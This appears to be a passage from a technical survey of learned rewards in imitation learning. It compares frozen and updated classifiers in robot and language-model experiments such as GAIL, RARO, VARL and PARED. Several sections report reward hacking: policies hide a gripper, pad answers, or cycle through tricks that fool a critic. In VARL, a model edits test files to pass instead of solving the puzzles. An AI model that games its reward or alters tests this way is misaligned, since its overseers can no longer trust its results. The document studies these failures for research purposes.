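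In the most telling experiment, a simulated arm had to learn from 100 human demonstrations to lift a red cube with two irrelevant blocks nearby. An ordinary adversarial classifier reached perfect accuracy by memorising where the blocks lay at the start of each demonstration. Generic regularisation can't prevent this, because the classifier needs the red cube's position to judge the lift. The policy trained with TRAIL scored about 180 out of a possible 200, while one trained the same way but without the early-frame penalty scored about 30. Without image augmentation, the scores fell to about 10 and 5, so the penalty doesn't replace augmentation.

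Two further checks support the explanation. When training episodes started with block positions copied from the demonstrations, the ordinary classifier could no longer use those positions as a cue, and the policy trained with it did much better. TRAIL also scored 25 held-out demonstrations about the same as its training demonstrations, while the ordinary classifier soon scored the held-out ones below 0.5, as if the agent had produced them.

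The penalty works only on cues that are visible in the early frames. If the demonstrator always withdrew the arm along the same path after lifting, a classifier could learn that path without being penalised. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) proposes a more general approach, which favours features that predict the label consistently across settings. One version needs varied demonstrations, which a small archive from one demonstrator may not provide.

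TRAIL's classifiers, like Xu and Denil's, kept training on the agent's behaviour. ORIL used the penalty with stored data alone, which improved results on two arm tasks and worsened them on Stack Banana.

### Choosing what to contrast

For language models, an obvious incidental cue is which model wrote the answer. Suppose a developer wants a small model to answer as helpfully as GPT-4 and trains a classifier to tell GPT-4's answers from the small model's. The classifier can succeed by recognising the verbs and formatting GPT-4 uses most. A policy could then earn a high reward by imitating the formatting.

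Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations for LLM Alignment*, recommend a different contrast. They first fine-tune the small model on the demonstrations (behaviour cloning), then use the fine-tuned model's answers as positives and the initial model's answers as negatives. Both sets come from nearly the same model, so the classifier has fewer stylistic differences to rely on. They predict that contrasting the fine-tuned model with GPT-4 would work worst, because their answers are closer in quality and the main remaining difference is which model wrote them.

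Their reward is log D − log(1 − D). For an ideal classifier this equals

$$r(y|x) = \log \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y|x) - \log \pi_0(y|x)$$

where x is the prompt, y the answer, π_SFT the fine-tuned model and π₀ the initial one. The reward is high for answers that fine-tuning made more likely, so optimising it pushes the model further in the direction in which fine-tuning already moved it. This can improve on cloning if the direction is good. But fine-tuning also teaches the small model some of GPT-4's mannerisms, and the reward favours those too.

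Sun and van der Schaar tested the method on prompts from a public dataset about harmlessness and helpfulness. The small model was GPT-2 for harmlessness and the 2-billion-parameter Gemma for helpfulness. The fine-tuned model wrote several answers to each prompt, and they used the learned reward to select the best. GPT-4 then compared the selected answers with the fine-tuned model's ordinary answers and with answers selected using a reward model trained on preference comparisons.

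| Task | Compared with | Win | Tie | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Fine-tuned model | 67.7% | 14.7% | 17.6% |
| Harmlessness | Preference-based reward | 42.2% | 35.1% | 22.7% |
| Helpfulness | Fine-tuned model | 93.2% | 3.9% | 2.9% |
| Helpfulness | Preference-based reward | 31.8% | 29.8% | 38.3% |

A reward learned from demonstrations alone therefore did about as well as one that needed human comparisons. It also beat the two rewards that used GPT-4's answers as positives, according to separate public reward models. But GPT-4 both wrote the demonstrations and judged these comparisons, so it may have favoured its own style. Selection is also an easier test than reinforcement learning, because it can only choose among answers the fine-tuned model already writes, so giving a bizarre answer an enormous reward does no harm if the model never produces that answer.

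### Overconfident classifiers

*How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* (Yoon and Seo, 2026) studies classifiers trained on a small number of demonstrations and a million other samples. This imbalance biases the boundary between the classes, especially early in training. To correct for it, Yoon and Seo estimate how common each state and action is in the two datasets, then pull the classifier's score towards the ratio these estimates imply. They weaken this pull as training continues because the estimates are only approximate.

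With the added term, the classifier converged faster and separated the two datasets better. Yoon and Seo use its scores to weight behaviour cloning, not as a reward. With strong noise added to the states of a simulated walker, their policy scored 48.6, compared with 24.4 for the best comparison method and 1.3 for plain cloning. None of those methods used an ordinary classifier on the same mixed data, so the gap doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the added term.

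*Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for learning from several demonstrators of unknown skill. A classifier predicts which demonstrator produced each state-action pair, and the method uses this prediction to work out how likely the pair is to be expert behaviour. If one demonstrator acts expertly 90% of the time and another 10%, an expert pair is nine times as common in the first one's data. If the figures are 15% and 5%, it is only three times as common, and poor behaviour is almost equally common in both.

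With six demonstrators whose skill ranged from 10% to 90%, at least 99.8% of the pairs that the offline classifier marked as expert were correct. When skill ranged only from 5% to 15%, this precision fell to between 43% and 79%. On the simulated Ant robot, for example, the classifier found nearly all of the 3,000 expert pairs but also marked about 2,900 of the 27,000 other pairs as expert.

Pan and colleagues then refined the classifier on the agent's own behaviour, and precision rose to between 88% and 99.9%. Part of the gain may come from the refined version always marking the top-scoring tenth of the pairs as expert, which is the true share in these data. A real user wouldn't know that share. When Pan and colleagues raised the marked share to a fifth on Ant, the policy's return fell from 5,932 to 1,756.

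### Rewards without a classifier

Some researchers avoid classification altogether and reward similarity to the demonstrations. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Transport for Offline Imitation Learning*, match the steps of each stored episode to the steps of a demonstration at the lowest total cost. The reward for step t is

$$r(s_t) = -\sum_{t'} c(s_t, s^E_{t'})\,\mu^*_{t,t'}$$

where c is the distance between two states and μ* gives the amount of step t that the best matching assigns to step t′ of the demonstration. Every step has the same total weight, so an episode can't match all its steps to one convenient moment.

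Suppose a demonstration visits positions 0 and 10. An episode that visits 1 and 9 can match each step to a nearby demonstrated position, so its total reward is −1. An episode that stays at 10 for both steps must match half its weight to position 0, so its total is −5. A policy therefore can't collect the maximum reward by staying in a single state that resembles part of the demonstration. However, an arm that reaches the goal sooner than the demonstrator also loses reward.

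Luo and colleagues labelled nine locomotion datasets this way and trained policies with the offline algorithm implicit Q-learning. With one demonstration, the scores totalled 685.5, compared with 692.4 for true rewards and 588.5 for ORIL's reward with the same policy learner. With ten demonstrations, the method reached 694.3 and ORIL 618.3. In the one-demonstration test, two of the three Hopper datasets account for about 95 points of the 97-point gap, and ORIL did better on four of the nine datasets, so the method's advantage is mainly that it is more consistent. Labelling a million steps took about a minute.

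ReLOAD, the method in *From Novelty to Imitation*, measures familiarity instead of distance. A network with fixed random weights turns each transition between states into a list of numbers, and a second network is trained to reproduce those numbers, but only on the demonstrations. Its error should be small for transitions like the demonstrator's and large for others, so the error can serve as a reward signal, with smaller errors giving higher rewards. The paper reports results on standard offline benchmarks that are competitive with training on true rewards.

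### Which faults remain

The methods remove different faults, and most of them don't affect scores outside the data.

| Method | Memorised demonstrations | Incidental cues | False negatives | Scores outside the support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive-unlabelled learning | Reduced by the non-negative correction | Remain | Reduced if η is about right | Arbitrary |
| TRAIL | Reduced | Removed if visible in early frames | Helped only indirectly | Arbitrary |
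| Fine-tuned against initial model | Reduced, since new samples are cheap | Fewer signs of authorship | Remain, since some initial answers are good | Arbitrary |
| Optimal transport | No classifier to memorise them | Remain | None, since it uses no negatives | Low if the distance is meaningful |
| ReLOAD | Possible | Remain | None, since it uses no negatives | Usually low, not guaranteed |

State C, which no episode visited, illustrates the first three rows. Both p_E and p_U are zero there, so the positive-unlabelled loss contains no term for C, whatever the value of η. TRAIL adds a term only for the early frames of recorded episodes, so it adds none for C. Even with perfect labels and no incidental cues in its data, a classifier can give C a score of 0.97.

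Better training might make such errors rarer, but they would have to become very rare. In the earlier example of 1,000 unseen states, cutting each state's chance of an inflated score from 1% to 0.1% still leaves a 63% chance that at least one state has an inflated score. Reducing that 63% to 1% would require cutting each state's chance to about 0.001%, a thousandth of the original 1%.

Another approach is to pretrain a general reward model on recordings of many robots and tasks, so that fewer states are unfamiliar to it. Good accuracy on unseen tasks would be evidence of generalisation. But recordings of people and robots attempting a new task still contain few of the odd states that an optimiser might find, so a test on them, like a test on other held-out data, would largely miss the model's errors in those states.

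Optimal transport and ReLOAD do better at C because they tend to give low rewards to unfamiliar behaviour. Luo and colleagues only label stored episodes, but someone could apply their formula to a new one. The protection would then depend on how distance is measured. Luo and colleagues use cosine distance, which compares the direction of two lists of numbers and ignores their size, so a state with every reading doubled counts as identical to the original. Like pessimism, low rewards for unfamiliar states would steer the policy away from C even if C were a better way of doing the task.

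To lower the reward in unfamiliar states without replacing the reward model, Xu and Denil built a classifier that estimates whether the model's predictions are reliable in a given state and sets the reward to zero if they aren't. In the lifting task, the reward dropped as soon as the gripper left the camera's view, which removed the incentive to hide it. The classifier could do this because its unlabelled data came from the agent's own experience, which included the states the agent was exploiting.

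## The case for updating the classifier on the policy's own behaviour

Xu and Denil's reliability classifier could recognise a hidden gripper because the agent had already tried hiding it. More generally, no dataset collected in advance contains the mistakes that a future policy will find, because the policy finds them by optimising a reward that didn't exist when the data were collected. So the policy has to act, and the classifier has to train on its behaviour as new negative examples.

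The earlier example of 1,000 unseen states, each with a 1% chance of an inflated score, shows the appeal. The builder of a frozen classifier has to get all 1,000 right beforehand. With an updated classifier, only the ten or so inflated scores need correcting, and nobody has to look for them, since optimisation leads the policy straight there. (This assumes that correcting one state doesn't inflate others, which retraining a neural network can't guarantee.)

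### The adversarial loop

The standard form of this idea comes from Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*. Their method, GAIL, starts with a set of demonstrations and an untrained policy, then repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the states it visits and the actions it takes.
2. Adjust the classifier to raise its scores on the demonstrations and lower them on the new recordings.
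3. Adjust the policy to earn more reward, where the reward is −log(1 − D).

In the paper a high score marks the policy's behaviour, so the policy tries to lower it. With the labels reversed to match ORIL's, the whole procedure looks for a solution to

$$\min_\pi \max_D \;\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[\log D(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log(1-D(s,a))] - \lambda H(\pi)$$

Here π_E is the demonstrator and H(π) measures how random the policy's actions are. Ho and Ermon set the weight λ on H(π) to zero on all but one task. The second expectation is over the current policy's behaviour, whereas ORIL's loss uses stored data there.

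If the classifier reaches its ideal score at every round, the inner maximum equals, up to a constant, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the policy's behaviour and the demonstrator's. This divergence measures how much two distributions differ, and is zero only when they are identical. The policy therefore does best when it visits every state and takes every action as often as the demonstrator does.

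Ho and Ermon also limit how far the policy can move in one step, so that noise in the estimates doesn't push it far in the wrong direction. The limit probably helps against exploitation too, because it keeps the policy close to behaviour the classifier has just trained on.

On the larger simulated locomotion tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, regardless of how many demonstrations it had. On the humanoid, GAIL matched the expert, while behavioural cloning never got above 60%. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations on Reacher, a simple arm task. These results show that updating the classifier on the policy's own behaviour can work. They don't show how well a policy trained against a frozen classifier would have done, because a cloned policy has no learned reward to exploit.

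The version in Stanford's lecture starts with the classifier of successful and unsuccessful states described earlier, trained on batches containing half of each. The policy then acts and learns from the classifier's scores, and every state it visits is added to the unsuccessful set before the next round. This set keeps growing, whereas GAIL takes its negatives only from the latest policy.

### Correcting the score of state C

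In the three-state example, the demonstrations were 90% A (the goal) and 10% B (wandering), while the unlabelled data were 10% A and 90% B. The policy settled in state C, which appeared in neither dataset, because C's score happened to be 0.97.

Now suppose the designer records that policy and rebuilds the negatives, taking half from the old unlabelled data and half from the policy's visits to C. The negatives are then 5% A, 45% B and 50% C, and the ideal scores become

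$$D^*(A) = \frac{0.9}{0.9+0.05} = 0.947, \qquad D^*(B) = \frac{0.1}{0.1+0.45} = 0.182, \qquad D^*(C) = \frac{0}{0+0.5} = 0$$

Over 100 steps, staying in C now earns nothing and staying in A earns about 95, so the exploit is gone. The classifier only needed examples showing that the policy goes to C and the demonstrator doesn't, so nobody had to notice that C was useless.

Updating the classifier on the policy's own behaviour removes exploits, but only after the policy has used them, so the lecture's claim that this kind of classifier can't be exploited is slightly too strong. The delay is acceptable in a simulator but less so on a real road.

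### When successes enter the negatives

Adding every visited state to the negatives brings back the problem that Xu and Denil found in GAIL, since some of those states are successes. The lecture's answer is that if the batches are balanced, the classifier will still output at least 0.5 for successful states. The density ratio shows when this is true. Writing p_N for a state's frequency among the negatives,

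$$\frac{p_E(s)}{p_E(s)+p_N(s)} \ge \frac{1}{2} \quad\text{exactly when}\quad p_N(s) \le p_E(s)$$

A successful state keeps a score of 0.5 or more only if it is at least as common among the positives as among the negatives. Balancing the batches gives the two sets equal weight, but it does not change how often a particular state occurs within each set.

The claim holds for successes taken as a single group. Every positive example is a success, so successes can't make up a larger share of the negatives than of the positives. A classifier that could see only whether the task was done would therefore never score success below 0.5, but a real classifier sees the whole image.

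In the lecture's task of putting a pencil case behind a notebook, suppose 90% of the example pictures show the case behind the left half of the notebook and 10% behind the right half. If the policy learns to use the right half, and right-half placements make up 60% of the negatives, the score for those placements is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.6), or about 0.14. If no example had shown the right half, the score would be 0, the same as for C.

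This needn't ruin training. A policy that loses reward on the right will try the left more often, and as its placements approach the mix in the examples, the scores recover. A score of 0.14 also beats the 0 that the classifier ideally gives to failures the policy has already tried. The danger is that a failure it hasn't tried might score 0.3 by extrapolation. And with the reward log D − log(1 − D), which several of these methods use, any score below 0.5 gives a negative reward, so the policy loses reward for every step it spends in a correct placement that scores 0.14.

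### A robot that practises alone

The lecture's evidence that the approach works is a result from *Self-Improving Robots* (Sharma, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023). A policy that cloned 50 demonstrations succeeded 26% of the time, while one trained by reinforcement learning with a learned classifier succeeded 62% of the time.

Sharma and colleagues trained a real robot arm to use camera images to do tasks such as hanging a cloth on a hook. One policy learned to do the task and another learned to undo it, so the robot could practise without a person resetting the scene. The classifier's positive examples were the last few frames of each demonstration, and its negative examples were the states the robot reached. Sharma and colleagues prefer updating the classifier to freezing it because nobody has to collect failures by hand, and because continually adding the robot's own states to the negatives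 makes the classifier harder to exploit.

The jump from 26% to 62% doesn't isolate the effect of the second reason. Unlike the cloned policy, the successful one had practised. It also used several critics at once, trained more often on the demonstrations, and had an extra loss term that pulled it towards the demonstrator's actions. A frozen classifier combined with the same practice might have produced some or most of the gain.

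Early in training the robot nearly always fails, so the classifier can easily tell the robot's states from successful ones. A classifier that does this perfectly gives almost no reward anywhere. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained the classifier on blends of positive and negative examples, limited how sharply its output could change, and augmented its images.

### What the loop costs

The most obvious drawback is how much the policy must interact with the environment. GAIL reduces the number of demonstrations needed, but Ho and Ermon found that it needed about as much interaction as it had taken to train the expert from the true reward.

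In *TAD*, Zhu and Wang (2026) trained a large robot-control model, the student, to put objects on a plate in simulation. The demonstrations, 12,800 snapshots of the arm's joint positions, came from a stronger model and stayed fixed throughout. Only the student's examples in the classifier's data changed. The student's success rate rose from 26.2% to 76.6% over 300 rounds of 256 attempts each. A comparison method, in which the stronger model scored the student's own actions, reached 81.6% with a fifth as many attempts. At half a minute each, the student's 76,800 attempts would take a physical arm 640 hours.

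Training can also stall without an obvious cause. In one of Zhu and Wang's early runs, the classifier distinguished the two models with about 99.8% accuracy, yet the student's success rate stayed at 25.4%. A later, less extreme classifier didn't help either until they raised the student's learning rate, after which success reached 68.8%. The runs differed in length, so the learning rate may not fully explain the improvement. Still, an accurate classifier isn't enough to produce a better policy.

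In adversarial imitation, the reward also changes while the policy is learning from it. A critic trained on the classifier's earlier scores estimates returns that the current classifier would no longer give, and the reward can change each time the policy gets close to maximising it.

### Forgotten failures

In the three-state example, the policy moves to A and stays there once the classifier gives C a score of 0. If the next set of negatives is again half old data and half *latest* behaviour, it contains A and B but no C. The loss then has no term for C, just as at the beginning. The network may keep scoring C low for a while, but the loss doesn't penalise it if the score rises. Meanwhile A has become common among the negatives, so its ideal score has dropped from 0.947 to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.55), or 0.62. The policy would now return to C if C scored only 0.63.

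The remedy is to keep old negatives. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, tested it on chat models that learn to imitate answers written by GPT-5. Their classifier compares a GPT-5 answer with the student's answer to the same prompt and learns to score the GPT-5 answer higher. The student's answers are the negatives, and they come from the mixture

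$$q_t^{\rho}(y|x) = (1-\rho)\,\pi_t(y|x) + \rho\, h_t(y|x)$$

where π_t is the current student, h_t is a pool of answers from recent versions of it, and ρ is the share taken from the pool, which they set to one half. The pool trains only the classifier. The student still learns from fresh answers. In the three-state example, C's ideal score stays at 0 for as long as the pool contains any visits to C.

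The pool also makes the reward less jumpy. The ideal reward in this setup is the logarithm of the teacher's frequency divided by the negatives' frequency, plus a constant for each prompt. Suppose the teacher answers one way 80% of the time and another way 20% of the time, and the current student does the reverse. With only current answers as negatives, the reward gap between the two kinds of answer is

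$$\log\frac{0.8}{0.2} - \log\frac{0.2}{0.8} = \log 16 \approx 2.77$$

If recent students were evenly split and the pool supplies half the negatives, the negatives are 35% the first kind and 65% the second, and the gap shrinks to

$$\log\frac{0.8}{0.35} - \log\frac{0.2}{0.65} \approx 2.01$$

The teacher's usual kind of answer still gets a higher reward, but the reward depends less on what the student happened to do in the last round. Pooling adds some bias, since 2.77 is the correct gap for the current student. Ma and colleagues prove that pooling lowers the overall error if it reduces variance by more than the squared bias it adds. They assume this condition but don't show that it holds in practice.

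They trained two student models of seven and eight billion parameters and had three other models judge their answers to four sets of prompts. A score of 50 means parity with a reference answer. Averaged over the prompt sets, students trained with the pool scored 1.0 to 2.0 points higher than students trained without it, for the same amount of classifier training. All 24 comparisons favoured the pool, but they share prompts and reference answers, so they aren't independent. The gains look small, but the method without the pool had improved one of the students by as little as 0.6 points under one judge.

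In one run, Ma and colleagues also tracked the classifier's accuracy on the student's latest answers. Without the pool, accuracy fell below 50% six times in 748 updates, so the classifier preferred the student's answers to the teacher's more often than not. With the pool, this happened once. They caution that the measure mixes changes in the classifier with changes in the student. The pool also holds only 4,096 comparisons, which covers about 16 updates, so examples of a failure can drop out if it doesn't recur within that time.

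### Demonstrations as a reward for language models

Developers often train language models on tasks with a *verifier*, a program that checks the answer, but many tasks have plenty of good examples and no verifier. For these tasks, *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) proposes RARO, in which one language model acts as both policy and critic. The policy reasons about a question and answers it. The critic reads an expert's answer and the policy's answer, reasons about them, and either picks the answer it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie. The critic gets a reward of 1 for picking correctly, the policy gets 1 when the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's, and each gets between 0.5 and 0.6 for a tie.

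Allowing ties keeps the reward informative once the policy is good. If two answers are equally correct, a critic that had to pick one would pick at random, and the policy would be trained on a random reward.

| Task | Cloning | Best other method without a verifier | RARO | Training with a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown puzzles, 1.5 billion parameters | 40.7% | 40.4% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
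| Mathematics problems, 7 billion | 42.3% | 49.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poems preferred to the expert's, 7 billion | 5.9% | 5.1% | 25.0% | none exists |

GPT-5 judged the poems. On the mathematics problems, the expert's answer is the correct answer, so the critic could do fairly well by checking whether the policy's answer matches it. But the critic seems to have learned more than that, because accuracy rose from 57.8% to 68.4% when Cai and colleagues had it choose among 16 of the policy's answers in a knockout tournament, with no expert answer to compare against.

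RARO also provides the clearest evidence that forgetting is a problem. Half of the critic's training examples come from a store of all the policy's past answers. When Cai and colleagues removed this store, the policy cycled through tricks that temporarily fooled the critic. After about 300 steps the critic's rewards swung wildly, and eventually it rated everything a tie. The 1.5-billion-parameter model then scored 35.4% on the mathematics problems, compared with 41.3% with the store, and did no better than cloning. Even with the store, rewards on the poetry task oscillated, though they trended upwards. Each training step took 15% to 32% longer than with a verifier, and RARO needed more steps.

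Sometimes a verifier exists but misses part of what people want. A program can pass every test and still be a poor repair, for instance because the model threw away the original code and started again. VARL, from Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, multiplies the two signals:

$$R(x,y) = \mathbb{1}[\,y \text{ passes the verifier}\,]\;\cdot\; D(\phi(y), x)$$

An answer y to a prompt x gets a reward only if it passes, and the reward is higher the more the answer resembles a human's. The function φ selects which part of the answer the classifier receives, such as the finished code without the reasoning that led to it. The classifier keeps training on the model's latest answers.

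VARL raised accuracy at repairing faulty programs from 50% to 65%, with edits about as small as a programmer's. A model trained on the verifier alone was about as accurate but rewrote whole programs. VARL was also tested on short stories, with a language model as the verifier, and raised the share of stories preferred to a human's from 2% to 22%. Training on the verifier alone did slightly better on that measure, but more than half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with about 10% of the human ones.

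The third task tested exploitation directly. The model had to solve an arithmetic puzzle and return a test file unchanged, but it could also pass by editing the test. Training on the verifier alone led the model to give up on the puzzles and edit the tests. When it was also penalised for moving away from its starting point, it still cheated more than 96% of the time at every penalty strength Damani and colleagues tried. They suggest that a cheating answer can reuse most of the wording of an honest one, so it incurs little penalty. VARL raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, with cheating at 1%.

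VARL's model started to cheat around step 30, then stopped. Damani and colleagues think that once cheating became common, the classifier learned to recognise it as the model's work. The density ratio supports this explanation when cheating is common. Cheating appeared in 10% of the demonstrations, so if 90% of the model's passing answers cheat, a cheating answer ideally scores 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9), or 0.1, and an honest one scores 0.9. But if only 1% cheat, a cheating answer scores 0.91 and an honest one 0.48. An ideal classifier would then encourage cheating until it was as common as in the demonstrations. Something else must have kept it at 1%, perhaps that the model rarely tried cheating any more and so never received the reward for it.

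### What new negatives can't supply

Interaction automatically provides a record of where the current policy goes and a label marking that behaviour as the policy's. That is enough to deal with C, which the demonstrator never visits and where nothing useful happens. But the label doesn't show whether the behaviour is good. If C had been a quicker way to insert the block, the classifier would still have scored it 0. Distinguishing a useful discovery from an exploit requires a new judgement from a person or something like a verifier.

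VARL's program-repair task shows how much depends on that judgement. When Damani and colleagues removed the verifier and trained on the classifier alone, the model learned to make small, human-looking edits, but its accuracy didn't improve. The size of an edit is visible in the demonstrations, but it's much harder to see whether the edit fixes the fault.

The designer also has to choose the classifier's inputs. When Damani and colleagues gave it whole stories instead of summaries, it relied heavily on length, and the model's stories swung between long and short in response. Zhu and Wang's classifier received the arm's joint positions but no information about the object or the plate. In one episode the robot put the object on the plate, then picked it up again and took it away. Their best policy achieved the goal at some point in 76.6% of episodes, but the object was still in place at the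 end of only 58.6%. Further training wouldn't make that classifier score a full plate above an empty one, because its input doesn't include the plate.

A low score also doesn't show the policy what it should have done. Ho and Ermon point out that GAIL has to discover better actions by random exploration, while a method with access to the expert can ask for them. To get such advice without an expert, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher*, train a generative model on the demonstrations and the policy's behaviour. They use it both to score what the policy does and to suggest an action in each state the policy reaches. They added the suggestions partly because the learned score can extrapolate poorly far from the demonstrations, and the two signals together worked better than either alone on robot tasks. But the suggestions come from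 the same demonstrations as the score, so in a state unlike any in the demonstrations, the suggested action is an extrapolation too. Only a new demonstration or a new judgement would add evidence about what the demonstrator wants there.

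## Frozen and updated classifiers compared in experiments

New negatives can't show whether a new behaviour is good, but they may still stop a policy from exploiting its classifier. The experiments that compared GAIL and the cloth-hanging robot with cloned policies included no frozen classifier, so they don't establish that updating is necessary to prevent exploitation. A fair test would train two policies from the same starting point, with the same demonstrations and algorithm, and update the classifier for only one.

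### Early tests with preferences

The first tests close to this used rewards learned from comparisons. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents on Atari games and simulated robots without showing them the score. A labeller picked the better of two clips, each one or two seconds long, and a network learned a reward that predicted these choices. Normally the labeller compared clips of the agent's latest behaviour throughout training, but in one variant all the comparisons came from the beginning of training. In both versions, a program with access to the true reward supplied about the same number of labels (700 for each robot task and 5,500 for each game).

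The variant did poorly. In Pong, it sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't score any, so it played extremely long volleys, repeating the same sequence of shots. Christiano and colleagues attribute this to the early clips, which captured only part of the true reward because the agent's behaviour changed during training. An agent new to Pong loses many points and wins few, so the network probably learned much more about losing than about winning from those clips.

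That frozen reward was trained only on a beginner's play. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, tested frozen rewards trained on much better data. They trained agents on nine Atari games using demonstrations and up to 6,800 comparisons, and updated the reward model throughout. For each game, they then froze the reward model from the best run and trained a new agent on it from scratch.

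The new agent did not do significantly better in any game, although having a complete reward from the start might have made learning easier. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where it found loopholes in the reward and its learned return kept rising while its game score collapsed. When the reward was still being updated, Ibarz and colleagues also saw scores drop while the learned reward rose, but only temporarily.

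The reported drop was large in only three of the nine games, so a frozen reward is often good enough. The updates also contained more information than a classifier of demonstrations would receive. When the agent found a loophole, the labeller could rank the resulting clip below honest play, whereas in adversarial imitation the classifier learns only that the clip came from the policy. Two experiments with language models test whether this weaker correction is enough.

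### Answers that grew too long

*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained small chat models, the students, to imitate GPT-5's answers to 200,000 prompts. The classifier starts as a copy of the student with an extra output that gives each answer a score. Like Ma and colleagues' classifier, it learns to score GPT-5's answer above the student's, while the student learns to write answers that score higher.

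For the frozen version, they first trained the student by cloning for one pass through the data. They then held the student fixed and trained the classifier on its answers for two passes. Finally, they froze the classifier and optimised the student against it. For the updated version, they trained the student and classifier together from the start, with one warm-up pass followed by two adversarial passes.

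After about 300 steps, the student with the frozen classifier began to write excessively long answers of up to 1,300 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). GPT-5's answers to the test prompts average 329 tokens. The student with the updated classifier did not begin to write excessively long answers over thousands of steps.

The frozen and updated classifiers also differed in their training data. The frozen one made two passes over the answers of one unchanging student, so it may have learned that student's quirks in detail, while the updated one saw answers from many versions of the student. Chi and colleagues could have separated this effect from that of updating by freezing the final updated classifier and training a new student on it, as Ibarz and colleagues did. Chi and colleagues also don't report how a judge rated the overlong answers.

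Updating the classifier also did not entirely remove the drift towards longer answers. On the same test prompts, answers from the five students trained with updated classifiers averaged between 372 and 439 tokens, compared with 318 to 329 for students that only cloned GPT-5. For these results, Chi and colleagues chose among saved versions of each student partly by checking that its answers had an acceptable length, which itself guards against this exploit.

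### A classifier with eight inputs

The classifier in that experiment is a full language model, so nobody can easily look inside it to find out why it favoured long answers. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, used one simple enough to read. Their method, PARED, reduces each answer to eight numbers: a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score from another language model, the shares of five topics, and the answer's length in tokens divided by 2,048. If z stands for these eight features, the classifier is

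$$D(z) = \sigma\big(w^\top P_2(z) + b\big)$$

where P₂(z) lists the features, their squares and the product of every pair, which makes 44 terms. The vector w contains one weight for each term, and b is a constant. The policy's reward is log D.

The demonstrations were 4,000 answers that GPT-5.1 wrote to 2,000 prompts, one for adults and one for children for each prompt. Each audience had its own classifier, but a single policy, a three-billion-parameter Qwen model, served both. In the main comparison, the policy cloned the demonstrations and then trained on the learned reward for 1,250 steps.

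Both versions began with a classifier fitted in the same way to the demonstrations and the starting model's answers. One version kept this classifier frozen, while the other refitted it throughout training, with half the weight on the original data and half on the policy's recent answers and matching demonstrations. Keeping the original data also guards against the forgetting described in the last section. Both versions used the same features, starting model and training settings, so this is a cleaner test than the previous one.

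| After fine-tuning on the demonstrations | Frozen | Updated |
|---|---|---|
| Mean answer length, first 50 steps | 574 tokens | 553 tokens |
| Mean answer length, last 50 steps | 1,480 tokens | 648 tokens |
| Held-out AUC near the end | 0.076 | 0.54 |
| Win rate against the original model | 58.1% | 85.8% |

*AUC* (area under the curve) is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen demonstration above a randomly chosen answer from the policy, with a tie counting as half. An AUC of 1 means the classifier ranks every demonstration above every policy answer. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and is what we would see if the policy imitated the demonstrator perfectly. At 0.076, the policy's answer outscores the demonstration about 92% of the time. The classifier learned from the demonstrations what to score highly, so a policy that nearly always outscores them is probably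 doing something the demonstrator wasn't.

An AUC below 0.5 doesn't prove exploitation, however. In the three-state example, the demonstrator spends 90% of the time in A (the goal) and 10% in B (wandering). A policy that always stays in A is a real improvement, yet it lowers the AUC to 0.45, while one that stays in C lowers it to 0. With a frozen classifier, the AUC is a useful warning sign that doesn't require the true reward. It is less informative with an updated classifier, which keeps learning to rank the policy's latest answers below the demonstrations, so the lengths are better evidence that updating helped.

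The weights show why the frozen classifier gave longer answers higher scores. In the adult classifier, length has a weight of 2.57 and squared length a weight of 2.75. Through these two terms, an increase from 574 to 1,480 tokens adds about 2.4 to the sum inside σ, which multiplies the odds D/(1 − D) by about ten. Length also appears in products with the other features, so this isn't its whole effect. The demonstrations average only 532 tokens, so the classifier extended a trend far beyond most of its data, as the block classifier did when it learned "further right is better".

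The starting model probably matters. After cloning, the model's answers were so close to the demonstrations on these features that the initial AUC was only 0.52. The frozen classifier had very little difference to learn from, so its weights may largely reflect chance. When training started from the original model instead, the initial AUC was 0.83, and answers did not grow much longer even with a frozen classifier. The policy trained with the updated classifier won 53.4% of direct comparisons with the policy trained with the frozen one, too close to 50% to show a clear difference, compared with 84.2% when training started after cloning.

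The win rates come from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which compared answers to 400 new prompts for each audience. It judged every pair in both orders, and Wiliński and colleagues excluded the pairs on which its two verdicts differed. Before any reinforcement learning, the cloned model won 79.0% of its comparisons with the original model. Training on the frozen reward lowered this to 58.1%, undoing much of the gain from cloning.

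Even when the classifier was updated, the policy moved away from the demonstrations. The distance between its answer lengths and theirs grew about fivefold during training, and a measure of the mismatch across all eight features roughly tripled. Both were small at the start, and the length distance stayed far below its value with the frozen classifier. But the policy improved according to the judge while becoming less like the demonstrator on these features, so closer imitation can't explain the gain.

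### Removing length from the inputs

Wiliński and colleagues also repeated the comparison without length among the features. The table gives win rates against the original model.

| Starting model | Features | Frozen | Updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| After cloning | With length | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| After cloning | Without length | 83.7% | 84.6% |
| Original model | With length | 67.0% | 72.1% |
| Original model | Without length | 83.2% | 84.6% |

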